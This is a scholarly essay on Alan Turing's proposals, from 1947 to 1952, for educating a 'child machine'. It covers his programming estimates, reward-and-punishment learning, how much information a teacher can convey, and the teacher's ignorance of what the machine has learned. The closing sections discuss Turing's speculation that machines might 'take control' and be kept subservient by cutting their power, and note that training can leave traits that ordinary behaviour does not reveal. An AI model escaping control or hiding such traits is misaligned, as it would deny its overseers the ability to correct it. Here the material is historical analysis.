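The second analogy compares the mind to an onion. We can explain some of its operations mechanically, so we strip them off like a skin to look for the real mind, and find another skin underneath. If the last skin has nothing in it, the whole mind is mechanical. Turing called both passages "recitations tending to produce belief" and said the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment. He then asked what people should do in the meantime to make it succeed.

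### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing expected the main problem to be programming rather than engineering. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the lower figures and still thought, as he had in 1947, that visual impressions took up most of the space. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind man, because it would not have to match its opponent's visual memories. This was half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer could hold only about 165,000 digits, but he considered 10⁷ practicable with existing techniques. He also saw no need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

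Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. If sixty people worked at this rate every day for fifty years, they would write

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which is just about enough to fill the store. With 250 working days a year the total falls to 7.5 × 10⁸, close enough for such a rough estimate. Turing added the condition that nothing should go into the waste-paper basket, and Muggleton remarks that he must have known how much does when people correct their programs. Muggleton also credits him with foreseeing computers with a gigabyte of storage by the end of the century. This overstates the figure, because Turing was counting binary digits and a gigabyte is eight thousand million of them.

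Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He objected that writing the whole program by hand would take too long, but he did not claim that it was impossible.

Turing could have used other parts of the same paper to make a stronger objection to writing the program by hand. His estimate covers the labour of writing 10⁹ digits but assumes that the sixty workers know which digits to write. To program a calculation, he explained, one asks a human computer how he does it and translates the answer into an instruction table, which works only if the person can say how he does it. Turing also agreed with his critics that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality. His example was a driver who sees a red and a green traffic light at the same time, and far more eventualities can arise in conversation than at traffic lights.

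### A notebook with blank sheets

Turing asked how an adult mind reaches its present state. He named three components: the mind's initial state, say at birth; its education; and other experience that we would not call education. He then proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind and give it "an appropriate course of education".

Turing guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. In the 1948 report he had put a university graduate's upbringing at twenty years. One full-time tutor would therefore spend about twenty working years on the machine, compared with a total of three thousand for the sixty programmers. Turing did not make this comparison, and it leaves out the labour of writing the child program and of educating machines that turn out badly. But it shows why he thought educating a child machine might be quicker than programming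 an adult mind directly.

The proposal saves work only if the child program is small. Turing supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook from the stationer's, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He added that mechanism and writing were almost synonymous from his point of view. This makes sense for a computer that stores its instructions as numbers, because teaching can then change what the machine does as well as what it knows. Turing only hoped that a child's brain had so little mechanism that someone could easily program something like it, and he left it to experiment to show whether so little would be enough.

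In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland calls these remarks "of a piece" with the 1948 idea that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine. In both, education does most of the organising. But the untrained cortex of 1948 was randomly connected, while a notebook is mostly empty, and the little it contains at the start may be quite orderly. One of the designs Turing went on to discuss begins with a complete system of logic.

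Turing listed experience other than education as a third component, but almost immediately wrote that he had divided the problem into two parts, the child program and the education process, and did not mention the third again. A human child learns a lot without a teacher, for example by moving about, dropping things or overhearing adults. The machine he had in mind might have no legs or eyes, so it would have to learn from lessons much of what a child picks up outside them.

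### Breeding a better pupil

Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, try to teach it and see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better or worse. Turing compared this process with evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

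Turing gave two reasons to hope that this process would be faster than evolution. The survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations. If he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that will correct it.

Turing's second reason requires the experimenter to understand what has gone wrong inside the machine, but Turing argued a few pages later that a learning machine's teacher will often know little about what happens inside it. Both claims can be true if the experimenter looks for faults only in the original design, which he wrote himself, and not in what the machine has since learned. But a weakness that appears only after long teaching could come from the design, the teaching or both, and the experimenter may have to guess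 the cause.

His first reason also has a drawback that he did not mention. The experimenter has to teach a machine before he can judge it. If a design's faults appear only late in its education, each round of the search takes almost as long as a full education. Fast circuits would not help much, because a human teacher cannot speak a thousand times faster. The experimenter therefore needs early signs that a design is promising, or a programmed teacher like the one Turing had proposed in 1948.

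The teaching would also have to differ from a normal child's. A machine without legs could not be asked to go out and fill the coal scuttle. Even if clever engineering overcame such deficiencies, Turing thought, the other pupils at any school would make "excessive fun of it", so it would need private tuition. He was not very worried about its lack of legs and eyes. He thought the example of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

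Keller learned a language without seeing or hearing, but her case is weaker evidence that a machine without a body could do so. She could touch and handle things, and her teacher began by spelling words into her palm. She also had a human brain, so her success does not settle how much mechanism a pupil needs at the start. Even so, Turing was more hopeful about teaching a machine a language in 1950 than he had been in 1948.

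### "Do your homework now"

Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching and that the teacher would also need an unemotional channel for giving orders in some language. He wrote that "opinions may vary" on how much the machine should contain before the first lesson. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, which it would then not have to learn. He described only the second design in detail.

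In this design, definitions and propositions take up most of the store. Each proposition has a status. It may be a well-established fact, a conjecture, a proved theorem or a statement given by an authority, or it may have the form of a proposition without being something to believe. Some propositions are "imperatives". The builder arranges the machine so that it automatically carries out the action as soon as it classes an imperative as well established.

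1. The teacher says, "Do your homework now".
2. The machine records "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" as a well-established fact. This is only a fact about the teacher, so no homework gets done yet.
3. The store already contains another well-established fact: "Everything that teacher says is true".
4. The machine combines the two facts and classes "Do your homework now" as well established.
5. Because this is an imperative, the homework starts.

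In ordinary logic a command is neither true nor false, but Turing's machine handles commands and facts in the same way, so it needs no separate motive for obeying. Anyone who can get a command classed as well established can make the machine act on it, and the third step classes everything the teacher says as well established.

A machine that accepts everything its teacher says as true will record his mistakes as well-established facts and reason from them. It will also carry out his harmful orders. In both cases the machine's logic is sound, and the fault lies in the premise that the teacher is always right. If the teacher contradicts himself, the machine could derive every imperative it can express, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. He cannot fix this by admitting that some of what he says is false, because the machine would have to accept the admission as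 true, and the admission contradicts that same premise.

Turing's list of statuses suggests a fix. The machine could record what the teacher says as "statements given by an authority" and promote it to well-established fact only after checking it against other things it knows. It would then no longer do its homework simply because the teacher said so, and someone would have to decide how much checking is enough. This is a small example of the conflict between discipline and initiative from the 1948 report. The premise about the teacher is at least stored in the machine rather than built into it, so the machine could in principle give it up, but Turing did not describe how a well-established fact might lose its status.

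Turing did not think the machine's inferences had to satisfy the most exacting logicians. It might, for example, have no "hierarchy of types", which was Bertrand Russell's way of avoiding paradoxes such as the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. The hierarchy ranks classes in levels and lets each contain only things from lower levels. Turing argued that a machine without this safeguard was no more bound to commit fallacies than people are bound to fall over unfenced cliffs. The teacher could use his authority to protect it from paradox by telling it to use only subclasses of classes he had already mentioned, much as one tells a child not to go too near the edge.

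The most important imperatives for a machine without limbs would concern its own reasoning. At each stage of a proof, the rules of logic allow a very large number of next steps. The choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both would be sound. One of Turing's sample imperatives tells the machine to use the syllogism in Barbara whenever someone mentions Socrates. (Barbara is the traditional name for the pattern "all men are mortal, all Greeks are men, so all Greeks are mortal".) Another tells it not to use a method that has been proved slower than another. The teacher might supply some of these imperatives, and the machine might arrive at others by generalising from its own experience. It would then be improving its own methods, which Turing had wanted from a machine since 1947.

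### Fixed rules and changing rules

Turing had noticed in 1948 that the idea of a machine changing its own methods seems to conflict with the fact that the rules by which a machine operates cannot change. In 1950 he still held that these rules are "quite time-invariant", but he explained that the rules that change in learning are of a "less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity."

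The homework machine has both fixed and changeable rules. It is built to carry out any well-established imperative, and that rule never changes, but the imperatives in its store are added and removed. In the P-type, fixed rules determine how pleasure and pain change the entries in the table. Muggleton connects this with the universal machine, which treats the rules of other machines as data and can therefore alter them.

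Turing suggested that the reader might draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, but he did not explain it. Presumably the Constitution corresponds to the machine's fixed rules, since it sets out how Congress makes and repeals laws, and the laws correspond to what the machine learns. The parallel is loose because the Constitution includes a procedure for amending it, which can itself be amended, while a machine's most basic rules include no such procedure.

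The changeable rules also affect how well the machine would play the imitation game. An interrogator could unmask a machine that never made mistakes. Earlier in the paper, Turing described programming the machine to make deliberate arithmetic errors to avoid this. In section 7 he wrote that teaching would deal with human fallibility "in a rather natural way", because learned processes never give completely certain results, and if they did the machine could not unlearn them. He also wrote, oddly, that fallibility "is likely to be omitted". Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, takes this to mean that the teacher can leave it out of the lessons because the pupil will pick it up anyway.

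### A puzzle about guessing

Turing thought it "probably wise" to include a random element in a learning machine. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A searcher could count upwards from 51 or pick numbers at random until finding one that works. Picking at random removes the need to keep track of which numbers have been tried, though the same number may be tried twice. The drawback of counting is that there may be "an enormous block without any solutions" at the start.

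The answer to Turing's puzzle, which he did not give, is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. No other number in the range works. The systematic method does much better than random guessing on this example. Someone who counts up from 51 reaches 81 on the 31st try, while someone who guesses at random among the 149 numbers, with repeats allowed, needs 149 tries on average and has only about a 19 per cent chance of succeeding within 31.

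Turing knew that the number of solutions matters, since he said that repeated guesses are not very important "if there are several solutions". Suppose that 15 of the 149 numbers were solutions. Random guessing would take about ten tries on average, wherever the solutions were. Counting would take about as many if they were evenly spread, but 135 if all 15 came at the end of the range. Random choice therefore protects against a bad starting place when there are many solutions, but wastes many tries when there is only one.

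Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, or some other criterion, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. This is plausible for polite conversation, but less so for reciting a particular poem. He also pointed out that evolution searches at random, and has to, because nothing could keep track of the genetic combinations already tried.

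In the puzzle, unlike in evolution, a wrong guess gives no hint about where to look next. Evolution makes small random changes to organisms that already work reasonably well and keeps the improvements. Turing had written to Ashby about the same procedure in 1946. A learner that can keep partial successes therefore has a much better reason to use chance than one that makes independent guesses.

### Chess or English

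Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and he closed the paper by asking where to begin. Many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to equip the machine with "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English. The teacher could point at things and name them, as in the normal teaching of a child. Turing said he did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both.

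In 1948 Turing had preferred games to languages. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* traces the greater prominence of language in 1950 to his critics in Manchester. At a seminar there in October 1949, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that a machine could play a routine game of chess because people can specify the rules. Around Christmas Turing read a lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who held that speech separates human beings from the other animals, and he marked the passage in which Jefferson cites Descartes on parrots. This account explains well why the imitation game uses conversation, but it explains less about the teaching plan, in which Turing kept chess as an equal alternative.

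### How seriously Turing meant it

Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and former student, wrote in the 1990s that Turing meant the paper less as deep philosophy than as "propaganda". Turing wanted to persuade people that computers could behave in ways they would have to count as intelligent. Gandy remembered that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, and read some passages aloud to him with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Gandy did not say which passages, but the one about other children teasing the machine at school is an obvious candidate.

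Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, agrees that Turing's descriptions of the child machine are often tongue-in-cheek, but holds that he had the "very serious intent" of outlining a research programme. The 1948 report supports her, because Turing had already set out the idea of educating an infant-like machine there, writing for his employers rather than the public. The jokes and propaganda may have affected only how he presented the idea in 1950.

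Scholars who take the proposal seriously still disagree about what Turing was recommending. Gonçalves treats the imitation game as a thought experiment and the learning machines as the practical part of the paper. In his view, a machine programmed in advance is irrelevant to the game, because Turing compared this to hiding a man inside the machine. But that comparison comes from a lecture of about 1951. In the 1950 paper, Turing accepted that sixty programmers "might accomplish the job" and objected only to the time it would take.

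Muggleton finds three strategies in section 7: programming everything, learning from blank sheets, and combining learning with logic, probabilities and background knowledge. He thinks Turing recommended the third. Turing did insist that the teacher needs a language for giving orders, but the simple child needs one as much as the child with built-in logic does. Turing presented the two designs as alternatives and did not choose between them. Muggleton works on inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that starts from logical background knowledge, so his reading also makes Turing a forerunner of Muggleton's field.

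González Fernández (2025), in *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, treats the proposal as a real project and argues that algorithms alone cannot complete it, because an adult mind can examine and critically revise its own thinking, whereas following an algorithm takes no insight. For example, a drunken neighbour who tries each key on his ring in turn is following an algorithm while only half conscious. González Fernández also relies on John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules for the symbols, without understanding the language.

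The drunken neighbour example shows that some algorithms need no reflection, but not that no algorithm could produce reflection. Turing expected that machines would soon observe the results of their behaviour and modify their programs to achieve some purpose more effectively, which is at least part of what critical revision involves. González Fernández would reply that the machine still has no insight into what it is doing. He believes that something remains of Turing's onion when the mechanical skins are gone, while Turing suspected that nothing does.

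In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) argues that the proposal had a political purpose. He reads Turing's humour as satire aimed at intellectuals who wanted to protect their own position, and suggests that Turing believed child machines would help distribute power in society, because individuals would educate them rather than large corporations or states. Gonçalves draws on writings from 1947 to 1951, and in some of them Turing does mock intellectuals who fear for their jobs. But section 7 gives little support to the claim that individuals would educate the machines, because Turing refers there only to a teacher and an experimenter and does not say who employs them.

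## What teacher and pupil can learn of each other, 1950–1952

A teacher has to get what he knows into the machine, and afterwards he may want to find out what has become of it. Turing discussed both problems between 1950 and 1952, in a lecture, a radio talk, a broadcast discussion and the last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He gave a fairly exact account of how much a teacher can convey by reward and punishment. He said less about how much the teacher can learn about the machine, and he did not seem worried that it might be very little.

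### A rule that needs no feelings

In 1950 Turing defined a reward signal as one that makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal as one that makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

The rule does not specify how far back a signal should apply. Suppose a pupil makes a mistake in the third line of a poem but is punished only after finishing it. If the signal affects only what came shortly before it, he will become less likely to recite the last line, which was correct, and will keep making the mistake. In the P-type, a signal acted on every tentative entry, however old, so the punishment would have discouraged the mistake but also everything else the pupil had not yet made permanent.

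The remark about feelings kept the teaching plan out of a dispute that Turing could not settle. In January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which Copeland prints. Jefferson complained that machines "show no delight at having done something never done before". Turing could have granted this without changing his plan, because the rule does not require the machine to feel delight.

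### How much a blow can teach

Turing wrote that, "roughly speaking", if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of these signals. He did not name a unit, but the statement holds if information is measured in binary digits, or bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

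If each signal is either a reward or a punishment, a teacher can send 2ⁿ different sequences of n signals. If nothing else reaches the pupil, the teacher can steer him to at most 2ⁿ different results, so the signals convey at most n bits. Ten signals, for example, can single out one lesson from at most 1,024. The pupil's own random choices don't raise this limit, because they carry no information about what the teacher wants.

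The P-type learned much more slowly than the limit allows. Each changeable entry in its table held one binary digit, so an ideal pupil would need only one signal per entry. If 0 brought pain, the answer had to be 1. But after pain the P-type chose again at random, with an even chance of repeating the mistake, so it needed two signals per entry on average.

Turing's example was "Casabianca", Felicia Hemans's 1826 poem that begins "The boy stood on the burning deck" and that generations of British schoolchildren learned by heart. He imagined a child who has to discover the text by asking yes-or-no questions, as in the parlour game Twenty Questions, and who is hit for every "no". By the time the child could repeat the poem, he would "probably feel very sore indeed".

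Turing did not work out how sore the child would be. In its usual form, the poem has ten verses with about 990 letters and 240 spaces, or 1,230 characters if we ignore the punctuation. A child who knows no English has to treat the 26 letters and the space as equally likely, so each character takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. A child who knows English can guess much of each line from what came before. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, estimated that each letter in a long English text carries only about 1 bit of uncertainty. The poem therefore contains roughly 5,850 bits for the first child and 1,230 for the second. Each child needs at least that many questions, and the number of blows depends on how the child asks them.

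| How the child asks | Questions | Blows |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the possibilities each time, knowing English | 1,230 | 615 |
| Halves the possibilities each time, knowing no English | 5,850 | 2,900 |
| Goes through the alphabet: "Is it A?", "Is it B?" | 17,200 | 16,000 |
| Goes through the alphabet: "Is it something other than A?" | 17,200 | 1,230 |

Halving the possibilities is the most efficient way to identify a letter, but a machine that learns by reward usually can't find out whether the next letter is in the first half of the alphabet. It has to act and wait for the signal, which is more like trying the letters one by one. That takes fourteen tries per character on average.

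If the child reverses the question, almost every "no" becomes a "yes" and he gets only one blow per character. He could also go through every possible text and ask whether the poem is a different one. He would then get a single blow, at the end, after more questions than anyone could ask. Turing's limit still holds if every "yes" counts as a reward. A kind teacher can reduce the pain, but the number of signals stays at least as high as before.

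The poem was an apt choice, whether or not Turing meant it to be, because the boy in it has all the discipline that Turing asked for in 1948 but none of the initiative. He stays at his post on a burning warship because his father ordered him to, and he keeps calling for permission to leave, not knowing that his father is dead.

### Marks out of ten, silence and chess

The limit holds only if each signal is one of two kinds and the pupil learns nothing from silence. A teacher who gives marks from one to ten can convey up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits with each mark. Silence can also be informative. Suppose the pupil performs 1,024 acts and knows that the teacher will punish exactly one of them. The timing of that single punishment tells him which act it was, which conveys ten bits. The limit would still hold if we counted every silence as a signal, but Turing counted only rewards and punishments.

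Most signals carry less than one bit, because the pupil can partly predict them. If he gets 90% of answers right, the teacher's verdict carries only about 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it carries about 0.08. A good pupil may therefore need a great many lessons to correct his last few mistakes. The same arithmetic applies today when people train a language model by giving a single score to a long answer.

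A larger exception is everything the pupil learns without the teacher. A child with eyes can read "Casabianca" in a book, and even a machine without senses can learn some things by calculating. In the 1952 discussion, Newman described a routine for chess problems in which White has to force mate in two moves. The machine picks a first move at random and analyses all its consequences. If the move fails, the machine prints that the move is wrong and stops. If the move works, the machine replaces the instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move, and from then on it gives the right answer immediately. Nobody rewards the machine, and the programmer need not know the solution.

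In the strict sense, Newman's machine receives no information, because the solution already follows from the position and the rules of chess. It still gets better at the problem, and Newman thought it fair to call this learning. Turing's limit therefore matters most for arbitrary lessons, such as the words of a poem. A pupil that can check its own attempts may need only a few signals from the teacher, or none.

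### Orders instead of blows

Because of this limit, Turing also wanted an unemotional channel. The teacher would use rewards and punishments only to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and would then send the orders through the unemotional channel. He expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

"Casabianca" illustrates how much a separate channel for instructions can reduce the number of rewards and punishments. Suppose a machine can print 27 characters and receive 27 different input signals, but has to learn which signal calls for which character. There are 27! ways to pair them, or about 10²⁸, so the teacher has to supply log₂ 27! ≈ 93 bits and needs at least 93 rewards and punishments. Once the machine has learned the code, the teacher can dictate "Casabianca" or any other poem without punishing it. The punishments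 only have to establish that the machine obeys, because its instructions arrive through the input signals.

The large P-type of 1948 fits this pattern, although Turing did not mention it here. He used pleasure and pain signals to turn it into a universal machine, which takes its instructions from its store. After that, he could have given it any further program without the two signals. Proudfoot identifies the unemotional channels with the P-type's sense lines. But a signal on a sense line could influence only the machine's next step, whereas the kind of order Turing described in 1950 can also stay in the store, like the command about homework.

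An order also achieves more if the pupil already knows something. In 1952 Turing imagined someone who could not grasp the double negative, the rule that whatever isn't not green must be green. His teacher might tell him that it is like crossing the road and then crossing it again, which brings you back to where you started. Turing supposed that when two sets of ideas have the same logical pattern, the brain may use some of the same parts for both, to save parts. The remark about the road would then reach the right part by a different route. He thought that if the brain does something like this, a digital computer could too. Jefferson replied, correctly, that nobody had such an explanation in terms of nerve cells and fibres, but Turing's proposal for computers did not need one.

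### Indexes, two keys and the cane

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a lecture for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester, described a machine that would get more use out of each signal. The machine would keep a chronological record of every statement it made or received and every move and card it played. It would look things up in this record using "indexes of experiences". One index might list words alphabetically with the times they occurred, and another might list patterns of pieces on parts of a Go board. Late in its education, the machine might also record parts of its own past states and so "remember what its thoughts had been".

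When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation, finds what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and decides accordingly. The past outcomes may conflict. Suppose the machine recognises three features of a Go position, and a corner move turned out well when it met two of them but badly when it met the third. Turing's first, crude rule was to do whatever has the most votes in its favour, so the machine would play in the corner by two votes to one. Later it might investigate this rule, again using an index, and find a better one. Turing expected even the crude rules to allow progress, because engineers sometimes solve problems by asking only whether one quantity rises or falls with another.

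The machine also needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, so Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Because the machine records each outcome under several features, one key press can affect many later decisions. The schoolmaster supplies no extra information for those decisions, so the machine is generalising from the one press, rightly or wrongly.

In time the machine would find other things desirable or undesirable because they had constantly accompanied pleasure or pain. Some signs of anger from the schoolmaster might become so ominous that he would no longer have to "apply the cane". This is conditioning of the kind Pavlov had studied in dogs. It also blurs Turing's distinction between the two channels, because the schoolmaster's anger arrives through the typewriter like any other remark but works as a punishment. The substitute is imperfect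 because the machine learns to avoid whatever makes this schoolmaster angry, which does not include mistakes he fails to notice.

Turing again wanted a random element, this time a tape of random 0s and 1s that the machine would use to make choices. An experimenter could fake some of the digits to control the machine's development. Turing reckoned that if the experimenter forced ten choices, about one machine in 1,024 or more would still get as far without help, because it would make the same choices by luck. By the arithmetic of the 1950 limit, forcing ten choices supplies ten bits of information, the same as ten perfectly informative rewards.

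Copeland notes that the indexes appear nowhere else in Turing's writings. In the 1952 discussion, Braithwaite raised a difficulty that applies to them. He said an engineer can easily build a machine that adjusts itself to one chosen feature of its surroundings, but people can adjust to almost any feature. They attend to whatever interests them, which depends mostly on their appetites and drives. A machine that people keep like a pet and give particular problems would not learn as variedly as they do. Braithwaite thought it might need appetites, and perhaps an emotional apparatus that switches to a different part of the machine when things go too badly wrong.

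Turing replied only to the last suggestion. He did not plan to teach the machine "to throw temperamental scenes", but thought something of the kind might occur as a by-product of genuine teaching, and that the teacher would mainly want to curb it. He did not answer Braithwaite's main point. The two keys mark outcomes as good or bad, but they do not determine which features of the world the machine should index.

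### A very slow pupil

In the same discussion, Jefferson said that parents and teachers intervene with children all the time, leaving them alone only in examinations, whereas mathematicians put a program into a machine once and leave it. Turing answered that a machine would need just as much intervention. He had tried to teach one "some simple operation", and it had learned so slowly that he had to intervene a great deal before he got any results. When Jefferson asked who had been learning, Turing or the machine, Turing replied, "Well, I suppose we both were."

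Turing did not say which machine he meant. Copeland takes the remark to allude to the P-type, and Proudfoot treats Turing's comments of 1948, 1950 and 1952 as descriptions of the same work. Turing did complain in both 1948 and 1950 that his method was too unlike ordinary teaching.

The results match less well. Organising a machine into a universal computer is more than teaching it "a few things" or a "simple operation". Turing may have been thinking of the more child-like methods he began in 1948 and gave up as too laborious, perhaps on a smaller P-type. He may also have tried something on the Manchester computer and left no record of it. The P-type is still the best guess, but the evidence does not show which lessons he meant.

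Turing hoped that a better machine would show "a sort of snowball effect". Each thing it learned would make the next one easier, and it would learn some of what the teacher had planned to teach without any special teaching. If it did not, he thought, the machine lacked something. The snowball effect is consistent with the information limit. The child who knows English needs about a fifth as many questions for "Casabianca" as the child who doesn't, because what he learned earlier has already ruled out most of the possible texts.

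### What the teacher knows of the pupil

In 1950 Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he called this an important feature of such machines. The teacher may still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Turing expected the ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine with a well-tried original design. He gave no reason, but the claim is plausible, because nobody has much cause to look inside a design that works. Also, as the education goes on, less and less of the machine's behaviour comes from the part that somebody wrote.

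He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment and succeeds only "with a struggle". Most possible programs would make a computer do something senseless or apparently random. Turing supposed that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the complete discipline of computation, but not enough to become random or get stuck in pointless loops.

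Turing used the teacher's ignorance to answer the view, usually attributed to Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He said this view "appears strange in face of this", and he did not present the ignorance as a danger. His reply is a good one. A defender of Lovelace could say that the programmers at least knew how to order the machine to learn, but this concedes that they may not know how to order what it learns. The objection then sets no clear limit to what the machine might do.

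The claim that behaviour stays partly predictable is harder to assess, because Turing did not say what the predictions would be based on. Presumably the teacher would go by what he had taught and how the pupil had behaved so far, as he would with a child. But elsewhere in the same paper Turing gave an example where watching behaviour does not help. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Anyone who read the program could work out every reply, but a thousand years of questions, at two seconds each, would cover fewer than two in a million of the possible numbers.

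Turing himself used this program to answer the argument that human beings cannot be machines because nobody has found the complete laws of their behaviour. He wanted to show that such laws can exist without anyone being able to find them by observation. A taught machine should be more predictable than his number program, because the teacher keeps correcting it until its behaviour satisfies him. But he can correct only what comes up in the lessons. In new situations, he may be hardly better at predicting the machine than someone trying to predict the program's reply to an untried number. Researchers can now test by experiment whether training can leave a trait in a machine that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

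Turing returned to the subject on 15 May 1951 in a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He likened anyone who tries to program an artificial brain to a castaway on a desert island trying to write a book about family life on Mars. The castaway has too little paper and would not know what to write if he had more. Turing was acknowledging that programmers might not know what to write, a difficulty he had left out of his estimate for sixty programmers, which covered only the time they would need. He thought that programming a machine to think would be closely related to teaching.

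In the talk he repeated his 1947 point that a machine can follow its orders without anyone foreseeing the result. When we put a seed in the ground, he said, the plant comes up whether or not we understand germination. He thought we should be pleased when a machine surprises us, as we are when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught him.

The comparison to a seed is more reassuring than it should be, because a gardener who knows nothing about germination still knows what will come up. People have sown the same seeds for generations. The first person to sow an unknown seed can't predict how it will grow or what plant it will produce. Turing's condition of a "well-tried design" would give the teacher some of that experience, provided that the new machine is similar to ones people have already taught.

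In the 1952 discussion, Turing returned to his 1948 idea that people see no intelligence in what they can explain. Once we can see cause and effect working in a brain, he said, we regard it as only "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". He said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we do not understand. A thinking machine would then be one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how. Copeland compares this with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, that intelligence is like "unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear once explored.

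Jefferson assumed that Turing meant our ignorance of the brain's wiring, but Turing said this was not at all what he meant. He knew the wiring of the Manchester computer, and it still sometimes did "something rather weird" that nobody had expected. Someone could have predicted it in principle, but that was usually too much trouble. The teacher's ignorance in the 1950 paper is presumably of the same kind. He could have a complete diagram of the machine and still not know what it had learned.

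### The schoolmaster and the mechanic

In the 1951 lecture, Turing made the teacher's ignorance a rule. He was considering what would prove that a machine could simulate a human mind. An elaborate machine might do well in any given set of tests, but its limits would show when it repeated the same kind of mistake and couldn't correct itself. A machine that learned by experience would be more impressive, but its builder could choose experiences that automatically built up a structure he had designed beforehand. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as having a man inside the machine.

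To prevent it, Turing divided the work between two people. A highly competent schoolmaster, who is interested in the project but forbidden any detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings, does all the teaching. The mechanic who built the machine keeps it in running order. If he suspects that it has been operating incorrectly, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there, but he may not teach. Turing added that nobody would adopt this procedure in the experimental stages, since it would only test the mechanic's good faith.

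Turing's own 1948 experiment did not meet this standard. He had been both schoolmaster and mechanic, and the training succeeded because he had already worked out the P-type's whole table, which the new rules would not have allowed. He had never claimed that the experiment proved anything about minds.

Proudfoot compares the schoolmaster of 1951 with the ignorant teacher of 1950. Both know equally little about the machine's workings, but for different reasons. The 1950 teacher doesn't know what is going on inside because learning has made the machine hard to follow. The 1951 schoolmaster must not know, because a lesson from someone who can't see the machine's structure cannot be a disguised way of building it. Turing also kept experts from judging the machine. In his 1952 version of the imitation game, a jury questions the machine, and he stipulated that its members "should not be expert about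 machines".

Under the rules, the mechanic decides when the machine is operating incorrectly, but Turing did not explain how the mechanic can tell a fault from a lesson with an unexpected result. If the machine uses its random tape and the tape has moved on, the repeated lessons will have a different result. A dishonest mechanic could therefore keep restoring the machine until it developed in the direction he wanted, without ever speaking to it. Each decision to keep or restore can contribute up to one bit, just like a reward or a punishment.

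### Turning off the power

At the end of the lecture, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", he thought, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In that satirical novel of 1872, a people have destroyed their machines after a scholar argued that machines were evolving fast enough to become their masters.

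In the BBC talk Turing raised the subject as one of the "irrational" reasons for disliking the idea of a thinking machine. Such a machine might be more intelligent than its makers, "and then where should we be?" People might keep it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but Turing thought our species would still feel greatly humbled. He said that pigs or rats might also supersede us in theory, but we have lived with them for so long that we no longer worry about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and said it "can give us anxiety". If it came at all, he expected it almost certainly within the next thousand years.

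Copeland calls these visions "comic-strip stuff", although he also thinks they show how well Turing understood the potential of the universal machine. Turing did not describe how machines would take control or what they would do with it. But his premise is serious and follows from his other work of these years. If education can bring a machine to the level of a human mind, there is no obvious reason why the machine would not go beyond it.

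In both broadcasts, Turing's remarks on control and on the teacher's ignorance come within a few minutes of each other, but he did not give the ignorance as a reason for the danger in either. In the lecture, the machines take control because they think better than we do, live longer and talk to each other. In the talk, he discusses humiliation more than harm. He came closest to connecting ignorance and danger in the lecture, where he said that the intellectuals would be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", but he presented this as work for people who feared unemployment.

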